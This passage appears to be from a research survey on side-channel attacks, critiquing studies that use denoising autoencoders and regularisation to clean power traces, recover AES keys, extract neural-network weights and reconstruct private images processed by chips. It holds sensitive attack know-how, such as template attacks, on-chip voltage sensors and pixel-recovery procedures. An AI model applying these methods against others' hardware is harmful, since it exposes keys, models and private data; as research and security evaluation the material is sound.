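Some of these gains may reflect weak attackers, since a better attacker might have needed the autoencoder less. *Make Some Noise* (2019) reports breaking an implementation protected by random delays with only three traces. The attack used a convolutional network trained with noise added to its input, and no separate cleaning step. Wu and Picek tried an attacker of this kind, but it failed against their delays. They suggest this was because their delays were harsher, their network was shallower and they had tuned the noise less carefully.

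The smaller gains are also uncertain because the counts vary within the paper. Static alignment takes 1,180 traces in one experiment and 901 in another, and averaging takes 1,754 averages in one and 1,054 in another. Wu and Picek don't explain the differences. If they come from chance in training, the improvement from 831 to 751 means little, and the autoencoder's lead over static alignment could be 9% instead of 30%. The result for random delays is much more certain because frequency analysis failed completely.

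### The case that averaging won

The autoencoder needs fewer recordings from the target than averaging does, although averaging gives the attacker better traces. With Gaussian noise, the attack needed 8,751 denoised traces or 1,754 averaged ones. Each average uses ten raw traces, so averaging took 17,540 recordings, about twice as many as the autoencoder. With uniform noise, the attack needed 4,880 denoised traces or 3,584 averages, which took 35,840 recordings.

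The 17,540 recordings can't all be separate, because this version of ASCAD has only 10,000 attack traces. Presumably Wu and Picek added fresh noise to the same recording ten times and averaged the copies. To do the same, a real attacker would have to make the chip repeat exactly the same computation, which is impossible if the chip draws new random numbers for every encryption.

It is also unclear how strong the noise was. The paper gives its variance as 8, but in their slides Wu and Picek give a standard deviation of 8, which would make the variance 64.

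### Training without clean traces

An attacker who can't switch the protections off can use traces cleaned by an older method, such as averaging, as the training targets. If the noise is random, the network can still clean traces better than the older method does.

Let the noisy trace be y = x + e, where x is the clean trace and e is noise with mean zero. Suppose the training target is t = x + e′, where e′ is separate noise, also with mean zero and independent of y. A network trained with squared error approximates the average target for a given input, and

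E[t | y] = E[x | y] + E[e′ | y] = E[x | y].

With enough training data, the noise in the targets cancels out and the network learns the same denoiser as it would from clean traces. If the target is an average of ten recordings that include y itself, it contains a tenth of y's noise, and the ideal output becomes

x̂ + (y − x̂)/10,

where x̂ = E[x | y]. The network then makes nine tenths of the best correction.

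In the experiment with Gaussian noise, the attacker needed 6,073 traces after denoising with an autoencoder trained on averaged traces, fewer than the 8,751 needed with clean targets. Wu and Picek suggest that the averages contained even less noise than the original recordings. But in their own results, the attacker needed 1,054 averaged traces and only 831 original ones, which suggests the opposite.

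For misalignment, however, the autoencoder did worse than the method that supplied its targets. When it was trained on statically aligned traces, the attacker needed 1,604 traces, compared with 822 when it was trained on clean targets. Attacking the aligned traces directly took only 901. Random noise in the targets averages out, but leftover shifts put a peak in slightly different places, so the average is a low, broad hump. With one network trained on both problems, the attacker needed 8,989 traces for Gaussian noise and 942 for misalignment. The misalignment result was still no better than static alignment alone.

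Without clean traces, the main benefit of a denoising autoencoder is that the attacker can do the averaging in advance. The attacker averages repeated measurements from a device they control to train the network, then uses it to clean single traces from the target.

### What the attacker knew about the mask

The chip measured for ASCAD uses masking, a defence that splits each secret value into random shares. AES replaces bytes using a fixed table, the S-box, and the chip hides the table's output by combining it with a fresh random byte, the mask. An attacker would normally have to combine leakage from the mask with leakage from the masked output, since neither alone reveals the real output.

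Wu and Picek's formula for the value under attack includes the mask. To test a guess at the key, the attacker has to calculate this value for every attack trace, which requires knowing each trace's mask. A real attacker wouldn't know the masks. Wu and Picek never say outright that they are known, but it is hard to see how else the attack could work as described. Wu's doctoral thesis, *The Circle of DL-SCA* (2023), repeats the study with the same formula.

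The trace counts are therefore effectively those for an unmasked chip. The comparisons between cleaning methods are still valid, because every method had the same help, but they are not evidence that an autoencoder defeats masking. Wu and Picek leave that question to future work.

Masking also undermines the approach that doesn't use clean traces. Karayalçin and colleagues point out that an attacker who doesn't know the masks can't tell which traces share the same hidden values, and so doesn't know which to average.

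### Later trace cleaners

Karayalçin and colleagues avoid the need for clean traces by training a diffusion model to remove noise added to recorded traces. They then give it an unaltered recording and have it take one further denoising step, which removes some of the original noise.

Tweedie's formula shows that an attacker can, in principle, denoise measurements without clean examples if the noise is Gaussian and its variance is known. The best correction then depends only on that variance and the density of the noisy observations, which the attacker can estimate from noisy recordings alone.

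On ASCADv2, a newer dataset with stronger masking, this cut the number of traces needed for a collision attack by about 40%. A collision attack compares moments when the chip may be handling related values, and it needs no profiling. The dataset's traces also include shuffling, which Karayalçin and colleagues disabled for the analysis. Their method removes measurement noise but keeps the effects of other calculations running in parallel, because the model treats them as part of the signal. This limit matters for neural networks because an accelerator that performs many multiplications at once produces many such effects.

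*A Preprocessing for Side-Channel Analysis Using Denoising Autoencoders* (Morita, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) also works without profiling. It targets systems-on-chip, which put processors, memory and other units on one piece of silicon, so an attacker has to find the leakage among a lot of unrelated activity. Its denoising autoencoder performed as well as or better than existing noise-reduction methods. The work aims to improve security testing, where an attack that fails only because of noise is little evidence that a chip is secure.

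Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning-based improved side-channel attacks using data denoising and feature fusion*, use a different denoiser, a U-Net with LSTM layers. A U-Net is an encoder-decoder network with direct links that pass fine detail around the narrow middle, and LSTM layers carry forward information from earlier in a sequence. The researchers report that the denoiser greatly reduces the effect of noise on attacks. The paper's most striking result, a key recovered from 30 ASCAD traces, is for their new attack network and doesn't measure the denoiser's contribution.

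Differences between devices remain a problem. Wu and Picek expected autoencoders to help but did not test this. *Cross-Device Deep Learning Side-Channel Attacks using Filter and Autoencoder* reports that a deep-learning attack alone could fail when the profiling and target microcontrollers were similar but not identical, and adds a filter and an autoencoder to handle the variation. *Noise2Clean* applies unsupervised learning to the same problem.

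Training only to minimize squared error also has a weakness, because a network can achieve a low error while removing the signal that depends on the secret. Suppose a trace has 700 equally variable points, and the secret affects five of them and accounts for 10% of the variance at each. A network could reproduce everything except the secret's contribution and miss only 0.07% of the total variance, yet its output would be useless to an attacker. This is a good reason to add other training goals, as some later autoencoders do.

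### From keys to network weights

Attacks on a neural network's weights use similar traces to attacks on keys, since both are used to recover a fixed secret from computations on known inputs. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) carried out a template attack on a microcontroller as it multiplied a known input by the first weight of a small network. They recovered all 32 bits of the weight in 99% of trials with 171 traces, and in every trial with 263 or more.

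Fillo and colleagues used no denoiser, although the noise in a single trace was two to three times as large as the difference between neighbouring Hamming weights. Combining evidence from many traces was enough to recover the weight. The wrong candidates that took longest to rule out were the true weight divided by 2, 4, 16 or 256, which differ from it only in the exponent in floating-point format. But they attacked only one weight, and they profiled the same board they attacked, using 50,000 traces.

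Graphics processors are harder targets because they run many operations in parallel. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) used electromagnetic traces to recover all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network running on an Nvidia Jetson board. They set some inputs to zero so that each result depended on a single weight, and typically needed 100,000 to 300,000 traces.

They cleaned their measurements with a simple moving average over three to five clock cycles, because the processor doesn't always run a given calculation in the same cycle, which spreads out the leakage. Wu and Picek's autoencoder had its clearest successes on timing problems like this one, so a trained network might be able to realign the leakage, which a moving average only blurs.

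Horvath and colleagues also placed an antenna one metre from a graphics card running Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, with glass in between. They recorded two million traces and averaged them in groups of 500. Assuming they already knew seven neighbouring weights, they tried to identify the eighth from 5,106 candidates in each of three weight matrices. The correct value ranked first in one matrix and fifth and twelfth in the others. They don't consider the attack practical yet.

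Averages like these could serve as training targets for an autoencoder. An unmasked network repeats the same computation whenever it receives the same input, so the obstacle posed by masked encryption doesn't arise. Learned models are already common in this field, and *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) mentions several that identify a network's architecture from its traces. But direct tests of denoising autoencoders on neural-network traces appear to be very rare or nonexistent, and the case for using them there rests mostly on the similarity to encryption.

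A simulation with noise-free traces gives some idea of how much denoising autoencoders could help, because a perfect denoiser would produce such traces. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026), fewer than ten of these traces were enough to recover a full AES key, but 150,000 were not enough to recover every weight of an eight-layer image classifier correctly.

One cause is rounding. In the 16-bit format studied, numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0078 apart. If the running total is 8, adding 0.001 or 0.002 leaves it at 8, so the chip handles identical values for two different weights. If this happens for every input the attacker tries, cleaning the measurements cannot separate the two weights. Another cause is that the data vary less in deeper layers, which gives the attacker less to compare.

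An approximate copy of the network was much easier to get. For the eight-layer classifier, 5,000 noise-free traces were enough to match the original's accuracy, but 200,000 were not enough for ResNet-18, a deeper network. Even a small amount of noise could raise the number of traces needed a hundredfold, and at realistic noise levels the first layer alone took more than ten million. A good denoiser could therefore let an attacker use far fewer traces in the early layers, but it would not solve the problems that exist even without noise.

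All of these attacks combine many traces of the same secret, but a private input may leave only one. In Wu and Picek's experiments, the convolutional attacker needed at least 751 traces after cleaning to find a single byte of a key. That figure doesn't translate directly into the quality of a recovered picture, which doesn't have to be exact. But being able to clean a single trace is more valuable for inputs than for keys, because the attacker has no repeated recordings to average.

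## Which regularisation choices make a reconstruction attack stronger?

Regularisation affects how well a network cleans or translates a single trace. It is anything in training that steers the network away from accidental detail, such as the noise in its particular training traces. It strengthens an attack when it removes that detail, but if it is too strong, it also removes the leaked information. Most of the evidence comes from attacks on encryption keys and from ordinary image tasks, so it applies to private inputs only by analogy.

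### Noise as a penalty on sensitivity

A denoising autoencoder's loss has no explicit penalty. *SCARL* (2020), a paper on attacking the cipher Ascon, notes that the training set regularises the network implicitly. When the noise is weak, a short calculation gives the implicit penalty.

Let r(x) = ψ(φ(x)) be the network's output for an input x. During training, the attacker adds Gaussian noise ε with mean 0 and variance s² to each component of x. The Jacobian J is the table of slopes ∂rᵢ/∂xⱼ, which show how much each output changes when one input changes slightly, and ‖J‖² is the sum of their squares. For small ε, r(x + ε) ≈ r(x) + Jε, so the expected error is

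E‖x − r(x + ε)‖² ≈ ‖x − r(x)‖² − 2(x − r(x))·J E[ε] + E‖Jε‖².

The middle term is zero because ε has mean 0. In the last term, the components of ε are independent, so their cross products average to zero and each squared slope gains a factor of s². This leaves

E‖x − r(x + ε)‖² ≈ ‖x − r(x)‖² + s²‖J‖².

Adding weak noise of variance s² to the input acts like adding a penalty to the ordinary reconstruction error, equal to s² times the square of the network's sensitivity to its input. The network therefore learns to give similar outputs for inputs that differ only slightly, such as two noisy traces of the same computation.

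The calculation ignores the curvature of r, which adds another term of order s², multiplied by the clean error x − r(x). Alain and Bengio, who give this proof, assume that this error goes to zero as the noise does. A network with a narrow code doesn't meet this condition, and neither does one that translates traces into images, since the translator can't recover the image exactly even without added noise. But if the translator's output is close to the posterior mean, its errors average to roughly zero over the inputs that could have caused a given trace, so the extra term roughly cancels.

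The formula is exact for a linear network. In the earlier example of a number with variance 4 and noise with variance 1, the estimate a·y had error 4(a − 1)² + a². The first term is the clean error, and the second is the noise variance times the squared slope.

Noise can also go inside the network. Dropout sets randomly chosen internal units to zero at each training step. Poole, Sohl-Dickstein and Ganguli (2014), in *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks*, show that for a linear decoder and squared error this adds a penalty proportional to

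p(1 − p) Σ (hᵢ‖wᵢ‖)²,

where p is the probability of keeping a unit, hᵢ is the unit's value and wᵢ is its list of outgoing weights. The penalty is large when the output relies heavily on one unit, so the network tends to spread information over several. If units are scarce, spreading a strong feature reduces the error more than spreading a weak leak, and the leak may lose out.

Poole and colleagues tested whether dropout improves denoising. They trained two autoencoders on 12×12 patches of photographs with the same input noise, and used dropout in only one. The average error was 3.2 without dropout and 2.5 with it, a reduction of 22%. The comparison isolates the effect of dropout and measures reconstruction directly, but it covers only photographs and one noise level.

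### Penalties on the code and the weights

Rifai, Muller and colleagues (2011), in *Learning invariant features through local space contraction*, penalise the slopes of the encoder alone. Their contractive autoencoder minimises

‖x − r(x)‖² + λ‖J_φ‖²,

or the same expression with cross-entropy in place of squared error. Here J_φ is the Jacobian of the code with respect to the input, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The encoder and decoder share the same weights. Otherwise the encoder could shrink the code and the decoder could enlarge it again, which would reduce the penalty without making anything more stable.

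Rifai and colleagues prefer the contractive penalty to input noise because they discard the decoder after training and use the code for classification. Input noise stabilises the final output directly but the code only indirectly. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker wants the output, so by the same reasoning input noise is the better choice for trace cleaners and translators. The contractive penalty would better suit an attacker who only wants to identify what a picture shows and can work from the code.

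Weight decay, also called an L2 penalty, adds λ Σ W² to the error, summed over the network's weights. For a linear encoder, this is identical to the contractive penalty. With a curved activation function, even a unit with large weights can become less sensitive by operating where the curve is nearly flat.

A sparsity penalty, usually λ Σ |hⱼ|, pushes most of the values in the code to zero for any given input. Arpit, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Why Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn Sparse Representation?*, show that denoising and contractive training also encourage sparse codes if the activation function has suitable properties. They warn about dead units, which respond to no input. A code can look sparse because many of its units are dead, which means the network has lost capacity.

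A narrow code limits how many numbers the encoder can pass on. With linear units, the best code keeps the directions in which the training data vary most, as principal component analysis does. *SCAUL* (2020), an attack that uses an autoencoder on power traces, says that its short code captures all the data-related information, so the attacker doesn't have to pick out the informative moments first. As with the trace cleaners, minimising squared error alone doesn't guarantee that the code captures all of this information.

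### How a penalty erases a weak leak

None of these penalties distinguishes a leak from noise. As Rifai and colleagues explain, the contractive penalty reduces the encoder's sensitivity equally in all directions, and the reconstruction error counteracts this only in directions in which the training data vary. A weak leak causes little variation in the data, so the reconstruction error does little to preserve it.

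Suppose a clean trace has two independent parts, ordinary activity with variance 4 and a leak with variance 0.01. A small linear autoencoder handles each part with one unit and uses the same weight w for encoding and decoding, so it multiplies the part by w². If the part has variance v, weight decay gives a total loss of

v(1 − w²)² + λw².

This is smallest at w² = 1 − λ/(2v), or at w = 0 if v is below λ/2. With input noise, the best factor is v/(v + s²). The table shows what is left of each part. The strengths are only examples and aren't comparable between rows.

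| Choice | Ordinary activity | Leak |
|---|---|---|
| Input noise, s² = 0.1 | multiplied by 0.976 | multiplied by 0.091 |
| Weight decay or contractive penalty, λ = 0.1 | multiplied by 0.988 | removed |
| Sparsity penalty, λ = 0.6 | a value of 2 becomes 1.7 | removed in 99.7% of traces |
| Code with a single unit | unchanged | removed |

The sparsity row assumes weights of 1 and a code that can take its best value. The penalty then moves every value towards zero by λ/2 = 0.3, and any value within 0.3 of zero becomes zero. Since the leak has a standard deviation of 0.1, the penalty almost always sets it to zero.

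Input noise is the mildest choice in this example. It shrinks the leak to a tenth of its size, so a later attack stage could in principle amplify what remains, though in practice rounding and the network's own errors may obscure it. If the output is already the final picture, as with a translator, the faint detail is missing.

Removing the leak entirely raises the reconstruction error by only 0.25% of the total variance, so reconstruction error is a poor guide to how strong the penalty should be. A better test is whether the complete attack succeeds on practice traces the network did not train on.

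### What the image comparisons found

Rifai and colleagues compared several of these choices on the same small network with 1,000 internal units. They trained it as an autoencoder, then used its encoder as the starting point for a classifier, and tuned the strength of each penalty separately. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the classifier's error rate was 1.78% with no regularisation, 1.68% with weight decay and 1.57% with randomly blanked pixels. It was 1.18% with Gaussian noise and 1.14% with the contractive penalty, a difference of four digits out of 10,000.

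On small greyscale photographs, blanking pixels gave an error rate of 49.03%, compared with 54.81% for Gaussian noise. The contractive penalty was best again, at 47.86%. The best kind of noise therefore depends on the data, even when everything else stays the same.

Poole and colleagues found a different order on the digits. Their denoising autoencoder led to 145 classification errors and their contractive one to 149. When they used dropout while training the classifier, the contractive autoencoder led to fewer errors, 109 against 128. The combination of input noise and dropout had the fewest errors in both cases, 138 and 99. These differences are too small and too dependent on the later training to establish a general ranking. The error counts also measure how useful the code is for classification, and a code that works well for recognising a digit may omit detail that a reconstruction needs.

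### Structure as regularisation

A network's design can regularise it without an added penalty term. A convolutional encoder uses the same weights at every position in a trace, so it can recognise a pattern anywhere without learning it separately for each position.

This design suits the cache and page-table traces that Yuan and colleagues collected from media software. The traces are long, but only a few entries depend on the private input, and their positions vary. Yuan and colleagues attribute much of their attack's resistance to noise to this design, and report that other network structures they tried were less robust. Different structures usually also differ in size and ease of training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design.

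If the private input determines when a memory access happens, an encoder that ignores position too much loses that timing and therefore the leaked information. Convolution alone preserves where a pattern occurred, but later layers that merge neighbouring positions gradually lose this information.

### Errors that squared error cannot tell apart

*SCAUL* derives squared error from an assumption about noise. If the noise is Gaussian with covariance Σ, the most probable reconstruction minimises

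(T̂ − T)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (T̂ − T),

where T and T̂ are the trace and its corrupted version. Errors at noisy moments count for less. If one moment has noise variance 100 and another has noise variance 1, the same error counts a hundred times as much at the second. Plain squared error treats all moments alike, which is right only if their noise is equal and independent, and *SCAUL* accepts that this makes it suboptimal.

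The weighting makes no difference for an ideal network, because the posterior mean minimises both versions of the error. Real networks have limited capacity and can't be accurate everywhere, so the weighting determines where they lose accuracy.

Squared error also ignores the shape of a trace. Suppose the true trace is (1, 2, 3, 4). The reconstructions (2, 3, 4, 5) and (2, 1, 4, 3) are both wrong by 1 at every point, so each has a mean squared error of 1. The first has the right shape at the wrong height, and its correlation with the true trace is 1. The second falls in two places where the true trace rises, and its correlation is 0.6.

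Hu, Shen and Vijayakumar (2024), in *Side-Channel Attacks Based on Multi-Loss Regularized Denoising AutoEncoder*, designed their method around this weakness. They argue that squared error overlooks the correlation within a trace, which carries timing information. Their method has three stages:

1. They train a denoising autoencoder on squared error alone. This gives the next stage a good starting point, and they use it to avoid overfitting and an excessive number of parameters.
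2. They transfer the trained weights to a larger system, in which several partial losses act on a shared autoencoder. Together these losses are meant to reduce noise while preserving the correlation within each trace.
3. When cleaning a new trace, they average the outputs that belong to the different losses.

The first stage is important because correlation ignores a trace's height. If one secret value produces the trace (1, 2, 3, 4) and another produces (2, 3, 4, 5), the traces differ only in height, so correlation can't distinguish them. It makes sense to use squared error as well as correlation, to preserve both height and shape.

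Hu and colleagues tested the method on four encryption datasets, of which XMEGA_ME, DPA_V2 and AES_GPU are very noisy and ASCAD is masked. The signal-to-noise ratio rose at least fourfold, and both template and deep-learning attacks needed over 55% fewer traces to find the key.

These results are strong evidence that the whole method helps, but they don't show how much the extra losses contribute. The method changes the loss, the training schedule and the final output at once, and averaging outputs can reduce errors by itself. For example, if three outputs have equally large errors with a correlation of 0.5 between them, averaging them cuts the squared error by a third. Isolating the effect of the losses would require comparing the method with an equally large system that averages the outputs of several autoencoders trained on squared error.

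A more direct way to protect the leak is to make it part of the training goal. *Playing with blocks* (2022) trains an autoencoder and a classifier together. The classifier receives the autoencoder's short code and has to predict a label that depends on the secret, so the total loss has the general form

reconstruction error + β · classification error,

where β sets the balance. A code that drops the leak now does badly on the second term, however small the leak's share of the variance. This needs practice traces with known secrets, which a profiled attacker has. For private images, the label could be the type of object shown, though the network would then have little reason to preserve details that don't help to identify it.

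Comparing losses at a single learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, can be misleading. *No (good) loss no gain* (Kerkhof, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compared eight losses for networks that recover keys. On one dataset, ordinary cross-entropy and two specialised losses worked when the learning rate was small. At a rate a hundred times higher, only one of the specialised losses still worked, and it did better than at the lower rate.

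To avoid this, Kerkhof and colleagues tried 100 random networks for each loss, retrained the best one ten times and reported the median result. The loss that performed best in most settings divides the cross-entropy for the correct labels by the cross-entropy for shuffled ones. Ordinary cross-entropy remained a good option. Their procedure comes closer to isolating the effect of the loss than testing on a single network does, but the network design still varies, because each loss was tested with the design that suited it best.

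### Losses that make pictures look real

A perceptual loss reduces the blur that squared error produces in pictures. It compares features instead of pixels:

‖F(x) − F(x̂)‖²,

where x̂ is the reconstruction and F stands for the internal values of an image classifier trained beforehand. Take the earlier example of an edge that could lie at either of two neighbouring columns, which squared error turns into a grey strip. If the classifier's features barely change when an edge moves by one pixel, a sharp edge at either column has a low perceptual loss, while a grey strip may not.

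An adversarial loss trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish real pictures from reconstructions. The reconstruction network is penalised whenever the discriminator identifies its output as a reconstruction, so it learns to produce pictures that look real. Some attacks also aim for realistic pictures, but do so by searching a generative model for an input that matches the trace.

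In the coin toss with an uninformative trace, answering 0 gives an average squared error of 1, and guessing +1 or −1 gives 2. A discriminator can always recognise 0 as fake, because the real value is never 0. If being recognised adds a penalty of μ to the loss, answering 0 has a total loss of 1 + μ. Guessing still has a loss of 2 if the network picks each value half the time, because the discriminator then can't distinguish the guesses from real values. Guessing therefore has the lower loss when μ exceeds 1.

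Whether such a loss strengthens an attack depends on what the attacker wants. It can make the content easier to recognise when the trace determines the content but not the fine texture. If even the content is uncertain, the attacker can't see this from the reconstruction, because the loss encourages the network to commit to one possibility. A fair test would train the same network on the same traces with and without the extra loss, then compare the pixel error and how often people or a classifier correctly identify the victim's picture.

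### Regularisation or more training data?

*To Overfit, or Not to Overfit* (Rezaeezade, Perin and Picek, 2022) found that collecting more practice traces doesn't always help, and that regularisation or a small change in the training settings sometimes does. *Strive to Fail* (Rezaeezade, 2026) gives detailed results for networks that recover keys.

One small network, trained on 50,000 traces from a version of ASCAD with random keys, needed 2,419 attack traces to find the key. It failed with 5,000 attack traces when trained on 100,000 traces, but needed only 520 when trained on 150,000. Another network also failed after training on 100,000 traces. When Rezaeezade halved the number of passes through the training data, this network found the key with 647 attack traces, but it then failed with the larger training sets.

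Such failures are exceptions on this dataset. In one set of 27 simple networks, 25 needed fewer attack traces after training on 200,000 traces than after training on 50,000. On AES-HD, a noisier dataset, 11 of 20 did worse with the largest training set than with the smallest. However, Rezaeezade chose these networks because they had found the key after training on the smallest set. Some of them probably succeeded by luck, so I would expect a few to do worse when retrained even if extra data were harmless.

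Rezaeezade also tested four kinds of regularisation, adding each one separately to the same networks: weight decay (L2), a similar penalty on the absolute size of the weights (L1), dropout, and early stopping, which ends training when the network stops improving. The tests covered eight combinations of dataset, network type and assumption about the leak, with 200 networks in each.

L1 and L2 regularisation helped most. On ASCAD, each roughly halved the average number of traces needed for an attack in three of four settings. L1 did slightly better than L2 on AES-HD, where the traces cover the whole decryption and include many irrelevant moments. L1 can push the weights for those moments to zero, whereas L2 usually only shrinks them. L2 made at most 2% of the networks worse in any setting, compared with at most 9% for L1 and between 5.5% and 29.5% for dropout.

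Each comparison isolates the type of regularisation, but somewhat favours the regularised networks. Rezaeezade tried 12 strengths of L1 and L2 for every network and kept the best result, while the unregularised network had only one result. If the penalty had no effect and retraining only varied the result at random, the best of 12 would still beat the original 12 times out of 13, and only about 8% of networks would get worse. L2 did clearly better than that. Dropout had nine strengths, so 10% of networks would get worse by chance. The average across the eight settings was 16%, so dropout seems to have done real harm. This is less certain because the original networks were the best 200 of 500 and some had probably been lucky, which biases the comparison against regularisation.

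The harm from dropout is consistent with its success at denoising photographs, because these networks had a different task and Rezaeezade kept their other settings fixed, although adding dropout often makes retuning necessary.

How much regularisation helps also depends on the network. In two of the settings, Rezaeezade looked separately at the ten best and ten worst networks. Regularisation made almost all of the best ones worse and greatly improved the worst ones. Luck in the original selection would produce some of this pattern, but the pattern also makes sense if a well-designed network already has about as much regularisation as it needs.

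## Can a chip's power use reveal the images it processes?

Researchers have recovered images from measurements of a chip's power use since 2018, starting with handwritten digits of 28×28 pixels and reaching colour photographs of 224×224 pixels in 2026. A private image usually passes through the chip only once, and how much that pass reveals depends largely on how the chip turns pixel values into electrical activity.

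### From pixel to measurement

A chip holds an 8-bit pixel as eight ones and zeros. When the convolution circuit multiplies the pixel by a kernel weight, its transistors switch on and off. According to Etim and colleagues, each switch charges or discharges a tiny capacitance, which draws current from the power supply and slightly lowers the voltage across the chip. A pixel with more ones usually causes more switching, and so a larger voltage drop.

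Wei and colleagues measured the current with a one-ohm resistor in the supply line. The voltage across it was only a few millivolts, about as large as the noise, so they had to amplify it.

An attacker who shares the chip can build a time-to-digital converter instead. This sensor sends a signal down a chain of logic gates and counts how many it passes in a fixed time. When the victim draws more current, the voltage falls and the gates slow down, so the count drops.

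The best model of the leak depends on what the circuit held before each new value. In the microcontrollers studied in *CSI Neural Network* (2018), the wires that carry data return to all zeros before every instruction, so loading a value flips as many bits as the value has ones (its Hamming weight). A line buffer doesn't reset, so its power use depends on how one group of pixels differs from the next. A plain white area can therefore use as little power as a plain black one.

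### What Hamming weight hides

Hamming weight is a poor measure of brightness. The pixel values 127 and 128 look the same, but 127 is 01111111 in binary, with weight 7, and 128 is 10000000, with weight 1. An image made of Hamming weights therefore has a sharp edge where a smooth sky passes from 127 to 128. Very different shades can also share a weight. 15 is nearly black and 240 is nearly white, but both are among the 70 of 256 possible values with weight 4. Only pure black (0) and pure white (255) have a unique weight.

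Suppose all 256 values are equally likely and the attacker reads the weight h without error. Each of the eight bits is then 1 with probability h/8. The place values of the bits add up to 255, so the posterior mean of the pixel is

255 × h/8 ≈ 32h.

This estimate is 223 for a pixel of 127 and 32 for a pixel of 128. Its root-mean-square error over all pixel values is 59 grey levels, compared with 74 for an attacker who measures nothing. On average, the reading supplies about 2.5 of the pixel's 8 bits of information.

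An attacker can narrow down a pixel's value by observing the pixel multiplied by several known weights. For example, 15 and 23 both have Hamming weight 4, but multiplying them by 3, 5 and 7 gives products with Hamming weights of 4, 4 and 4 for 15, and 3, 5 and 3 for 23. This method cannot separate some pairs, such as 15 and 240. Because 240 is 16 × 15, multiplying it by any whole number gives the same binary digits as multiplying 15 by that number, followed by four zeros, so the two products have the same Hamming weight.

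Black-and-white images avoid most of this ambiguity. The handwritten digits used in most of these experiments are therefore an unusually easy target.

### Handwritten digits from a line buffer

Wei and colleagues attacked an FPGA running a four-layer network whose weights were all +1 or −1. They tested the attack on MNIST digits and assumed that the attacker knows the image size and the network's structure but not its weights. Méndez Real and Salvador list the attack as requiring the weights, which conflicts with Wei and colleagues' description.

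The chip's supply wiring stores charge, so the power used in one clock cycle spills into the next and makes the raw trace misleading. Wei and colleagues fitted a charging and discharging curve to each cycle and used it to move the spillover from later cycles back to the cycle that caused it. They also filtered out high-frequency noise. They designed this cleaning by hand from a model of the circuit rather than learning it from training examples.

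The first of the two attacks, background detection, needs no profiling. If all the pixels under the kernel stay the same from one cycle to the next, few bits flip and the power is low. The attacker counts how many cycles fall into each range of power, sets a threshold where the count drops most steeply, and marks every cycle below it as background. The remaining cycles form a silhouette of the digit.

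Across 500 images, a 3×3 kernel gave silhouettes with 86.2% of pixels correctly labelled as background or foreground, and a separate classifier identified the digit in 81.6% of the silhouettes. With a 5×5 kernel, these figures fell to 74.6% and 64.6%. A window counts as foreground if even one of its pixels belongs to the digit, so larger kernels thicken the strokes and close gaps. As a result, the classifier mistook many other digits for an 8.

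The recognition rate is a more meaningful measure than pixel accuracy. Most of an MNIST image is background, so an attack can get most pixels right and still leave the digit unrecognizable. When Wei and colleagues raised the threshold far beyond its best value, recognition dropped sharply, but pixel accuracy fell only from about 85.6% to 83.3%.

Their other attack recovers actual pixel values, but the attacker must first run chosen images through the accelerator. With a 3×3 kernel, 12 pixels affect the power in each cycle: the nine in the window and the three that have just left it. Those 12 pixels have about 8 × 10²⁸ possible combinations of values, too many to try, so Wei and colleagues built a library, which they call a power template, from 300 images of digits. Each entry pairs a group of 12 pixels with the power use it caused under nine different kernels.

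To reconstruct a new image, the attacker looks up the entries whose power readings are close to the measured ones. This typically leaves many candidates for each cycle, but neighbouring windows overlap, so the right candidates must agree on the pixels they share. A search starts from one candidate and keeps adding the one that best matches the image built so far.

On 200 other digits, the classifier recognised 89.8% of the reconstructions with a 3×3 kernel and 79% with a 5×5 kernel. When Wei and colleagues skipped the search and averaged all the candidates for each pixel, recognition fell to 15% and 10%. By their measure, the average pixel error rose only from 1.65 to 2.98 on a scale of 0 to 255. The averages lost the edges of the strokes, which make up few pixels but define the digit. Wei and colleagues weighted every candidate equally, so a true posterior mean would have had a lower pixel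 error.

The researchers also tried both attacks on one mammogram, using the library built from digits. Both attacks recovered a recognisable outline of the breast, and the power template also recovered the gradual brightening towards the centre. This suggests that a library built from digits can work on other kinds of image, but one picture without an error score is weak evidence. The mammogram also has the large plain background that background detection requires.

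### One measurement, many multiplications

A microcontroller is easier to attack than an accelerator in one respect, because it multiplies numbers one after another instead of many at once. In *Recovering the input of neural networks via single shot side-channel attacks*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019) used this sequential processing to recover inputs from a single measurement of electromagnetic emissions, which depend on bit switching in much the same way as power use does.

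*CSI Neural Network*, an earlier paper by the same group, explains the method. The victim is a fully connected network, in which every unit of the first layer multiplies the same pixel by its own weight. The attacker knows all these weights and proceeds as follows:

1. Cut the trace into pieces, one for each multiplication of the pixel.
2. For each possible pixel value, calculate the product with every weight and count the ones in its binary form.
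3. Choose the value whose predicted counts correlate best with the measured pieces.

The known weights correspond to the 3, 5 and 7 in the example above. The attack also averages over noise, since each piece has its own noise but depends on the same pixel.

The group needed at least 20 multiplications to recover an input reliably, and recommended the attack for networks with 40 or more units in the first layer. They got a clean signal by opening the chip's package and placing the probe close to the silicon. On a noisier chip, an attacker can't compensate by recording more traces, because the input changes, so the first layer would need to be wider.

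The 2019 attack used MNIST digits, an ARM Cortex-M3 microcontroller and a neural network with 500 units in its first layer, according to Méndez Real and Salvador. A pixel counted as recovered if its value, on a scale from 0 to 1, was correct to two decimal places. One hundredth of this scale is about 2.6 of the usual 255 grey levels, so the test is fairly strict.

*Leaky Nets* (2021), by Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan, also targets microcontrollers but relies on timing visible in the power trace. Etim and colleagues credit it with recovering colour images, including some from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. This attack too assumes the attacker knows the weights, and the researchers switched off the microcontroller's other functions to make the trace easier to read.

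### A sensor on the victim's chip

In 2021, Shayan Moini and colleagues performed background detection without an oscilloscope, using a time-to-digital converter placed next to the victim's circuit on the same FPGA. The victim's circuit ran a network with binary weights on MNIST digits. According to Méndez Real and Salvador, the attack follows Wei and colleagues' approach and assumes that the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights but can't see or choose its inputs.

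Moini and colleagues averaged many traces, filtered out noise, and used a threshold to separate the digit from the background. Averaging is a serious limitation because the victim has to process the same image with the same kernel many times. They also ran the victim's circuit at only 1 to 5 MHz so the sensor could take more readings per operation.

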